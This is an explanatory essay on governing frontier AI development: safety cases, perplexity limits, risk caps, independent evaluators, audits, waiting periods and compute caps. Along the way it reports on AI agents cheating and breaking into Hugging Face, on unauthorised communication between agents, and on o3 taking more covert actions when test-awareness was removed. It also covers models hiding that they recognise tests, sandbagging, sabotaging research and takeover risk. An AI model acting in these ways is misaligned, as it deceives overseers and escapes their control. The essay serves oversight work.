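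Some of this addresses what went wrong in July. Impossible tasks seem to have led the agents to cheat, and the training team now has to look for such tasks. The automatic pause may not have helped, because it applies to alerts that nobody answers, and responders did investigate the June 27 alert and advised carrying on. The safety case requirement applies to training runs, but the break-in happened during an evaluation.

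A bigger weakness is that the veto belongs to OpenAI's own executives, whose company loses time and money whenever they use it. McKee (2026) argues in *Who Can Say No?* that control requires someone who can spot serious trouble, contest the decision, halt the system and reverse course, and who would face consequences for failing to act. OpenAI's procedure partly meets this standard, because the senior leaders responsible for a run answer for its safety in their performance reviews. McKee also asks who outside the organisation checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree. OpenAI would give auditors enough access to verify the safety case, but no veto. The dissent report may be the most valuable part of the procedure for an outside regulator, which could demand to read it.

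### OpenAI's shared limits, and perplexity as a yardstick

A company that decides not to use a new capability may lose ground to rivals that go ahead. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits for all frontier developers to accept. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested measuring progress towards these limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training.

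A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that really came next, its log-perplexity is

L = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and its perplexity is e^L. Lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, meaning that on average the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

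That was GPT-3.5's score. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He thinks advances in pretraining could bring another burst of progress as soon as 2027. All these scores come from a test set of OpenAI's internal source code (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026).

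The proposal is to agree on a first limit, defined by perplexity and other measurements, and on a concrete achievement that would allow developers to go past it. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for bad behaviour in the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki expects such monitoring to become less reliable as perplexity falls. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders extended the idea in a company post on keeping people in control, under which developers would have to show at each further threshold that their safeguards were adequate. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI's leaders wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, as reported in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal,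 2026).

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not set a number for the first limit or explained what would count as passing the check on monitoring. OpenAI also has not said who would review the evidence or who could order a pause.

Perplexity has advantages as a measure for setting limits. Developers already track it throughout pretraining, so they could see a model approaching the limit and stop there, which they can't easily do with something like hacking skill. It also reflects both better methods and more compute. Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls it a natural metric to create limits around.

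The greatest weakness of a perplexity limit is that it measures only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's own graph, although reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning made models far more useful in the almost three years between them. A perplexity limit would have captured almost none of that improvement. A developer could get around the limit by ending pretraining at 0.71 and using its remaining compute for reinforcement learning. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may be more informative now than it was in 2024, but a rule based on it alone would encourage companies to improve their models in ways it doesn't measure.

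Comparing developers is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit than they are. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If one developer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their models' losses per token are 910/1,000 = 0.91 and 910/1,300 = 0.70. The second model would appear to have reached Pachocki's next window despite predicting the passage no better than GPT-4.

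*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* solves this part of the problem by converting scores to a common number of tokens, which brings the second model in the example back to 0.91. Choosing the test text is harder, because rivals won't send their models to OpenAI to be tested on its source code, and a developer could lower its score by training on text that resembles the test. A neutral body would probably have to keep a secret collection of text that no developer had seen. The published figures are also uncertain, since OpenAI admits that it held back only a small amount of text for testing, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement.

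There is also no law connecting a perplexity score with a particular ability. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model in a certain class of language models predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which it has very low perplexity and still gets the answer wrong. Perplexity can also favour the less accurate of two models, because a model that has become more confident gets a better score only if its accuracy has risen to match. Perplexity is therefore a sensible trigger for closer scrutiny but a poor reason to grant permission.

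### A monthly limit on the risk of catastrophe

A regulator could limit the estimated risk directly instead of relying on proxies for it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes this as the most ambitious of several options. The government would appoint several independent assessors with employee-level access to the companies. Each would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking power from humanity. The regulator would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and each company's average would have to stay below a limit, such as 1 per cent a month.

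In the proposal's illustrative example, AI would take a year and a half at full speed to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover in that time. With the limit in place, the hope is to reduce that chance to about 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China.

Three companies over 17 months make 51 company-months. If each company-month carries an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^51, or about 40 per cent. By comparison, the AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

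The result is very sensitive to the assessors' accuracy:

| True risk when assessors report 1% | Chance of at least one catastrophe in 17 months |
|---|---|
| 0.33% a month (assessors three times too high) | 16% |
| 1% a month (assessors right) | 40% |
| 3% a month (assessors three times too low) | 79% |

The 79 per cent is higher than the 75 per cent that the proposal expects with no limit at all. In practice, the limit would stop constraining companies before the risk rose that far. A 75 per cent risk over 18 months is roughly 2.5 per cent per company per month. Assessors who underestimated it by a factor of three would report about 0.8 per cent, and every company could go at full speed without breaking the rule. If assessors instead overestimated the risk by a factor of three, the world would be safer, but companies would have to delay work whose true risk was well within the limit.

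A monthly limit doesn't determine the total risk either. If caution lengthened the same transition to 30 months and each company's risk stayed at 1 per cent a month, the total would rise to about 60 per cent. Keeping it at 40 per cent would require a monthly limit of about 0.57 per cent per company. The total also depends on whether the companies' failures are independent, and they may not be, because companies use similar methods and could share a fatal flaw. In the extreme case where all three fail together or not at all, the total over 17 months at 1 per cent a month would be only 16 per cent.

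It would also be very hard to tell good assessors from bad ones in time. Suppose that one assessor puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent per company-month and another puts it at 3 per cent, and three companies operate for a year without one. The first assessor would have given that outcome a 70 per cent chance and the second 33 per cent, so the result would favour the first assessor by only about two to one. Smaller incidents provide more data, but people would disagree about how much a break-in like the one at Hugging Face reveals about the chance of a takeover.

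The AI Futures Project still prefers this basis for permission in principle, because it rewards whatever makes AI safer. A company could gain permission by using an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but easier to oversee, or by promising to withdraw a model as soon as it misbehaves. It could also move quickly when it had a strong safety case. A rule that caps research compute at a constant percentage doesn't reward any of this. Such a rule also provides most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, although time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research.

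The same flexibility makes a risk limit the easiest of the three to corrupt. Records can be used to catch someone who misreports compute, but nobody can prove that an assessor who wrote 0.9 per cent really believed 1.3. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use a high estimate to punish a company it disliked. The choice of weights could also decide the outcome. Say three assessors estimate 0.3, 0.5 and 3 per cent. With equal weights, the average is 1.27 per cent, which is above the limit, and the company has to stop. If the highest estimate gets a weight of one-fifth and the others get two-fifths each, the average falls below the limit to 0.92 per cent and the company may continue, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. Using the same weights for every company prevents the most obvious favouritism, but not a general shift towards lenient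 assessors.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the same organisation in November, Westover (2026) argues that these problems are decisive for now. Westover says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so reviewers would fall back on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to approve. Companies would then carry on much as before, but with the reviewers' approval. Judging one deployment at a time would also miss the danger that someone steals a company's methods. If a company can lose its permission because a model behaves badly in a hacking test, it also has a reason not to run the test.

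Westover likens waiting for a safety case to fail to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The comparison is fair if capabilities jump unpredictably, but less so if they improve smoothly enough for reviewers to anticipate the danger. Westover would immediately impose simple limits, such as barring models less than six months old from AI research, and use the time to develop a science of risk assessment. Such limits would sometimes block safe models or allow dangerous ones, but an inspector could use dates and records to check whether a company had complied.

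## Independent evaluators: what they may see, how long they have, who pays them

The company that wants permission holds almost all the evidence needed to decide whether to grant it, so someone from outside has to examine that evidence. How far others should trust that person's report depends on how independent they are, what the company shows them and how long they have.

### Four tests of independence

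Four questions show where a company could influence its evaluator:

- Who chooses the evaluator? A company that picks its own can pick a lenient one.
- Who pays? An evaluator that lives on one client's fees has a reason to keep the client happy.
- Who may publish the findings? If the company can hold back the bad parts, a clean report means little.
- Who can end the arrangement? An evaluator that the company can dismiss has to weigh that before each criticism.

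METR has the best payment policy of the independent evaluators. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* rules out compensation for METR's risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free access to their models.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can make METR remove non-public information. It did so with most of the key evidence in METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic's research speed. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what was left out.

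METR does worst on the other two tests, because Anthropic chose it and can stop working with it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it isn't, partly for this reason and partly because METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it had to follow the rules for accountants. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, which is some evidence of independence. But that disagreement didn't stop a product launch, and nobody knows how well the relationship would survive one that did.

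The payment problem is sharper with commercial evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

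### What evaluators may see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model requests and reads its responses. The company may still give the evaluator much more than customers get, including versions from several points in training, a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. A working cyberattack shows that the model can produce one, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt might have worked. Black-box methods are also unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour.

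Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings. Evaluators can see the probability the model gave to each possible next token, and they can fine-tune it, which means training it further on data they choose. Fine-tuning often brings out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, so it gives a more reliable estimate of the most the model could do.

White-box access lets an evaluator examine all of the model's internals, including its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The evaluator can look for patterns in the activations that accompany lying, or change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. This offers the best chance of finding something that never appears in the model's output, although researchers can still misread what a pattern means.

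Charnock and colleagues pair each depth of access with a matching amount of information about training data, safeguards and the company's own tests. They suggest the black-box package for minor updates and the grey-box package for significant jumps in capability. The white-box package might suit a model that is a step-change from its predecessor, or a case where a deployment decision depends on the results. Deciding whether to permit a model's use is such a case. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. They think companies could already offer the grey-box package without much security risk.

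Companies have reasons to limit what evaluators see. An evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and design from its token probabilities alone, and one who visits several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Companies can reduce these risks by having evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. Accounts that expire and logs of who opened what also help.

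### Auditing the company as well as the model

Even a flawless test of one model can mislead people about the company that made it. A company may have a well-behaved public product alongside a research model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. It may also change a model's tools or filters a week after the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware, and how its staff make decisions. It also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

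| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box, a few internal documents | Abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box, safety cases, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, policies that staff ignore | Hidden training runs, skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
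| AAL-3 | Years; white-box, any system or decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers now and AAL-2 soon for those closest to the leading edge. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible when they wrote, but they thought quick investment might make AAL-3 ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 later that year. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for cases such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

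METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-2. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. But the assessment addressed only how fast research was going and wasn't an audit of the whole company.

To protect auditors' independence, the scheme would also require them to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies couldn't shop for a favourable auditor. People moving between auditing and AI companies would have to wait before starting the new job. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms, with the power to withdraw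 an auditor's accreditation. Several of the group work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in seeing demand grow.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. An AAL-3 audit costs several million dollars a year, far less than the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to put into its work with Accenture. It will probably be harder to find enough people who understand frontier models and don't already work for a developer.

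### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company on an ongoing basis, with roughly the same access as an employee. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having them as the first step of his plan for pacing. He says they verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.

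In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators who see only the final version of a model arrive too late. It points out that the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm during internal use, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff run the model.

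On October 15, Anthropic announced that METR had started work. Six METR staff have company hardware and desks, and can use internal tools and systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also names Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators and reports early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord promising outside evaluation. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that access isn't enough without expertise and repeatable tests (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

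OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 to match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

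Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning for an earlier report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This makes the report more open than the autumn one on Anthropic.

The four-company exercise had other weaknesses. The report came out on May 19, nine weeks after the assessment window closed on March 16, and by then a company could have been using a newer model. Companies could also leave at any point without public notice, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. If that is right, a company with alarming results could have dropped out, and readers would have seen only the companies that stayed.

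None of these evaluators can stop a training run, internal use or a release. They can report what they find, and if the company ignores them, they can object in public or leave. Anthropic stresses that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. Amodei's comparison with banking doesn't hold here. Bank supervisors may sit among the bank's staff, but they work for a public authority that the bank can't dismiss and that can order it to change its practices. Some US banks pay the fees that fund their supervisor, which is less worrying than it sounds because the bank doesn't decide whether the supervision continues.

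Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A report could have that influence if someone else had the legal power to block a step and had to read the report before agreeing to it.

### How much testing fits into a window

Time limits what even a fully independent evaluator can establish. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model sabotages its work less than once in 10,000 tasks. If the evaluator sees no sabotage in *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. This is close to 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without sabotage rule out rates above about 1 in 100, and ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. If the model sabotages one task, the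 bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the same claim requires about 47,000 trials.

Rates this low matter because companies use their models so heavily. If agents inside a company carried out a million tasks a month, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 failures a month.

If each trial is an eight-hour software task and the evaluator can run 100 at once, it can complete 300 trials a day. This example also allows ten days for setting up, analysing the results and writing the report.

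| Window | Days left for trials | Trials | Failure rate that a clean record rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 | 1,200 | Above 1 in 400 |
| 30 days | 20 | 6,000 | Above 1 in 2,000 |
| 90 days | 80 | 24,000 | Above 1 in 8,000 |

The longest window is about six times as long as the shortest but allows 20 times as many trials, because the fixed work takes up most of the shortest window's 14 days. With enough computers to run 1,000 tasks at once, even the 14-day window would allow 12,000 trials, enough to rule out rates above 1 in 4,000.

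Computers can't replace time for work that needs people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, set out three tiers of testing in UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- Tests that add manual work, such as devising new attacks on the model's safeguards, take one to two weeks.
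- The deepest tests take several weeks. They use teams of experts, and sometimes compare what people can do with and without the model.

By this guide, a 14-day window allows the first tier and perhaps a hurried version of the second. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A 30-day window is close to the 20 business days the European Union's code of practice treats as appropriate for most model evaluations, and is long enough for expert testing if the evaluator already has suitable tests. In 90 days, an evaluator could build tests for the specific model and also study how the company works, as METR did over eleven weeks.

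In practice, evaluators have often had much less time. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The publicly funded AISI was among those testing Sonnet 4.5, so public funding doesn't guarantee enough time. A longer window delays release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the evaluator may report on a version that nobody will use.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real work. An evaluator who tests thirty thousand small variations on one scenario learns little about any other. AISI found that a model's performance could differ greatly from one area of hacking to the next, so an evaluator can infer little about the rest from a poor score in one. AISI considered the science too immature for an evaluator to certify a system as safe.

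### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass any number of tests. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have speculated in their written reasoning that they were being tested, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026).

Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to measure how its thoughts about being tested affected its behaviour. When they removed those passages, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. In the first comparison, a test that left the reasoning unedited would have missed nearly half of the covert actions. These results come from one fairly old model, and the size of the effect could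 be quite different in newer ones.

Evaluators also learn less from repeated trials if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose it mistakes only a share *u* of the tests for real work and behaves perfectly in the rest. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate in real work is then about 3/(*u* × *n*). If *u* is one-tenth, 30,000 clean trials count as only 3,000, and they cannot rule out a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, running more trials does not lower the bound.

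Evaluators can miss signs that a model recognises a test if they count only how often it mentions being tested. Anthropic found unspoken signs of evaluation awareness in the activations of its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5 per cent, about eight times the rate in the model's written reasoning. With a newer tool that translates activations into text, Anthropic found such signs 16 per cent of the time, though none appeared in what the model wrote.

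UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a study, based on 25 expert interviews, of how well today's oversight would work on more capable models and how it could weaken. Apollo expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they know they are being tested, and thinks safety training may also make models better at hiding their reasoning. If Apollo is right, evaluators who rely on black-box access will probably learn less about each new generation of models.

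### Deeper access, checks on training, and AI auditors

Apollo wants evaluators to have access to a model's unedited reasoning and activations, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. Evaluators could then suppress the activation pattern associated with suspecting a test and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

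Apollo also proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to any form the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This rule would be fairly easy to enforce, since an evaluator can compare its own access with the methods in the company's test reports. But it would do little at a company that tests its own models badly.

Deeper access can also save time. With token probabilities, an evaluator can sometimes calculate that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular harmful answer, without asking the question 30,000 times. But this works only when the evaluator knows what the harmful answer would look like, and sabotage during an eight-hour task can take too many forms for that.

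Another approach is to check how the company trained the model. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

1. Training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never tried to during internal use.
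4. The developer would notice if the model reasoned about doing so.

Evidence for the first claim comes from the training tasks and the graders that scored them. A model can't distort this evidence by recognising that it is being tested. An evaluator who followed the training run that contributed to OpenAI's prototype might have noticed that severe cases of unauthorised communication between agents were becoming more common. METR recommends checking whether training has suppressed signs of worse misalignment, since a model penalised for visible cheating may have learned to hide it. But nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from a list of its training tasks and rewards, so a clean training record is weaker evidence than it looks.

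Both approaches produce far more material than people can read. At 20 minutes per trial, six people working full time would need about 33 weeks to review the 24,000 trials in a 90-day window. AI will have to do most of the reading, as it did for the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI auditors could review all of a company's AI research for signs that it had trained a model to underperform on tests. Brundage and colleagues add that an AI could summarise documents too sensitive for the company to hand over.

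An AI auditor can miss failures too, and if it misses half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. The auditor may also come from the company under review. METR used its free Anthropic tokens mostly for data analysis, so Claude presumably helped assess the company that makes it. Evaluators could have a rival company's model review the transcripts as well, and plant known failures among them to measure how many each model catches. Planted failures are a good way to detect careless reviewing, but they can't show how often an AI auditor would miss a kind of sabotage that nobody thought to plant.

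## Waiting periods and caps on automated AI research

A regulator could limit automated AI research without asking anyone to judge whether a model is safe. Under a waiting period, or deployment lag, a developer must wait a fixed time before using a newly trained model to improve future models. A research compute cap limits the share of a developer's compute that may go to frontier AI research and development.

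### What each limit forbids

SB 27, a California bill from December 2026, combines the two limits, and *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains how they would work. During the waiting period, a developer could still train the new model further, test it, serve it to customers, and run it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use its outputs to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. For example, an engineer at the company could not ask the new model to speed up the company's training code, but a customer could ask it to speed up the customer's own.

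A cap limits the percentage of a developer's compute that can go to training runs, experiments and research agents combined, whether the models involved are new or old. Within that limit, the developer may use any model that the waiting period allows for research. It can use the rest of its compute to serve customers, run safeguards or do safety research.

During a waiting period, the public can use a new model but the developer's own researchers cannot yet, which is nearly the opposite of a release delay. The AI Futures Project thinks this order would help society respond to new models. It would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or make its successor loyal to itself.

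### Fourteen days, 60 to 90 days and nine months

In November, Amodei listed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation. Häggström (2026) quotes the main passages in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from the data-filtering code that AI has written for years to a model that builds its successor without people taking part or understanding the work. He wants a principled way to draw a line between these extremes and considers a waiting period promising.

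| Proposal | Length | Models that must wait | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days after training | Each model that advances the frontier | Anthropic, by its own choice |
| Amodei's proposed law | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could lengthen it substantially | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Frontier developers |
| AI Futures Project | Perhaps nine months | Any model that does or assists AI research | US developers |
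| SB 27 | Not yet set | Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | The largest frontier developers |

The shorter waits mainly give evaluators time to test the model before it works on its successor's code. A nine-month wait would usually keep the AI that does research at least one generation behind the newest model, regardless of the test results.

### How much a waiting period delays the next model

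Suppose that building a successor takes 120 units of research work, and that a company can do 2 units a day with its old model and 3 with its new one. With no waiting period, the successor takes 120/3 = 40 days. If the company must wait 14 days before using the new model, it does 28 units with the old model and the other 92 with the new one, which takes another 30.7 days. The total is about 44.7 days, so the two-week wait delays the successor by less than five days.

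More generally, let *W* be the work needed, *L* the length of the wait, and *v*ₒ and *v*ₙ the speeds with the old and new models. The total time is

*L* + (*W* − *v*ₒ*L*)/*v*ₙ = *W*/*v*ₙ + *L*(1 − *v*ₒ/*v*ₙ)

The term *W*/*v*ₙ is the time the work would take with no wait, so the delay is *L*(1 − *v*ₒ/*v*ₙ).

The formula holds only while the wait is shorter than *W*/*v*ₒ, the time the old model would need to do all the work, which is 60 days in the example. With a 60-day wait, the company finishes the successor on day 60, just as the new model becomes available for research, so the delay is 20 days. A longer wait would not delay this successor any further.

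The delay also depends on how much better the new model is at research. If the new model were only 10% faster than the old one, a 14-day wait would set research back by about 1.3 days. If it were ten times as fast, the wait would set research back by 12.6 days. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage because a waiting period causes the most delay if AI progress takes off quickly, which is also when the danger is greatest, and little delay otherwise.

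Waits of more than 60 days begin to matter when a company builds several models in a row. Suppose every successor takes 120 units of work, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous model did. Each model has its own waiting period, and the company always uses the best model that has finished its wait.

| Waiting period | First successor ready | Sixth successor ready | Delay to the sixth |
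|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 40 | Day 109 | None |
| 14 days | Day 45 | Day 135 | 26 days |
| 60 days | Day 60 | Day 195 | 85 days |
| 90 days | Day 60 | Day 220 | 111 days |
| 270 days (nine months) | Day 60 | Day 330 | 221 days |

Under the nine-month rule, the company uses its original model to build four successors and half of the fifth, while the better models go unused, at least for research. The example exaggerates how quickly later models would arrive. With no wait, the sixth successor takes only five days to build, but in reality training takes weeks however good the researchers are.

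A developer could also shorten a wait by using a copy of the model saved during training. SB 27 counts from the last change to a model's weights, so a company that kept adjusting its research assistant would keep restarting the wait. But if a copy saved two weeks before the end of training counted as a separate model, its 14-day wait would be over when training finished, and the company could use that slightly weaker model at once. This would work less well against a 90-day wait, because a copy that old would usually be much weaker. A rule could prevent it by counting every copy's wait from the end of the training run.

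### Häggström's criticism of the 14 days

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks companies should stop building ever more powerful AI, considers Anthropic's offer extremely small. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control. If nothing happened during each 14-day wait, Anthropic would gain 84 days in total. He calls these assumptions optimistic and thinks six generations could be a gross overestimate.

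The delay formula strengthens his criticism. A 14-day wait delays a successor by the full 14 days only if *v*ₒ is zero, meaning all research stops while the new model is off limits. In practice, Anthropic's staff and older models would continue the research. At the speeds in the example, six waits would add at most 6 × 4.7 = 28 days of delay. The exact figure is 26, because by the later generations a company can build a whole model in less than two weeks. To get roughly the 84 days of delay that Häggström allows, the company in the example would need a waiting period of about 60 days.

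So the 14-day wait would do almost nothing to slow AI down, but it is easier to justify as a safety check and a rehearsal. Two weeks of testing could reveal that a model sabotages research before it has a chance to do so, although testing would only catch a fairly frequent fault that quickly. Anthropic would also have to work out which internal tasks count as improving future models, which would be necessary for any longer waiting period too. Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step.

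Amodei would like the longer wait but won't adopt it without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström's moral objection, which doesn't depend on the arithmetic, is that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do.

### How much a cap slows research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving compute from capabilities research to other uses. In their illustration, the share of a company's compute spent on making AI more capable falls from about 66 per cent to 20 per cent. The share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, which gives the company much more to sell in return for the lost research. The shares for misuse detection and for research that doesn't add capabilities each rise from 4 to 11 per cent.

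A percentage cap makes one large cut to research compute, then lets it grow with the company's total compute. If a developer has to reduce its research share from 60 to 15 per cent, its research compute falls to a quarter of what it was. If its total compute doubles every nine months, research compute returns to its original amount after two doublings, or 18 months, and reaches every later level 18 months behind schedule. Selling more to customers could shorten this delay, because the revenue would buy more chips and so increase the amount of compute that 15 per cent allows. In *RTFB*, a commentary on SB 27, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the pseudonymous AI researcher Roon supports other parts of the bill but is worried about its fractional compute caps.

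How much a cap on compute slows progress depends on whether people or AI agents do the research. In Cotra's simple model, the speed of progress on methods is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. Cutting compute to a quarter therefore halves the speed if people do all the work. If AI agents do it all, the cap also cuts their labour to a quarter, so the speed falls to a quarter.

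Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (extremely rapid, AI-driven progress) by about a year. They think that delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to spend the year preparing something more durable. Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 might also gain about a year, if one is quite optimistic.

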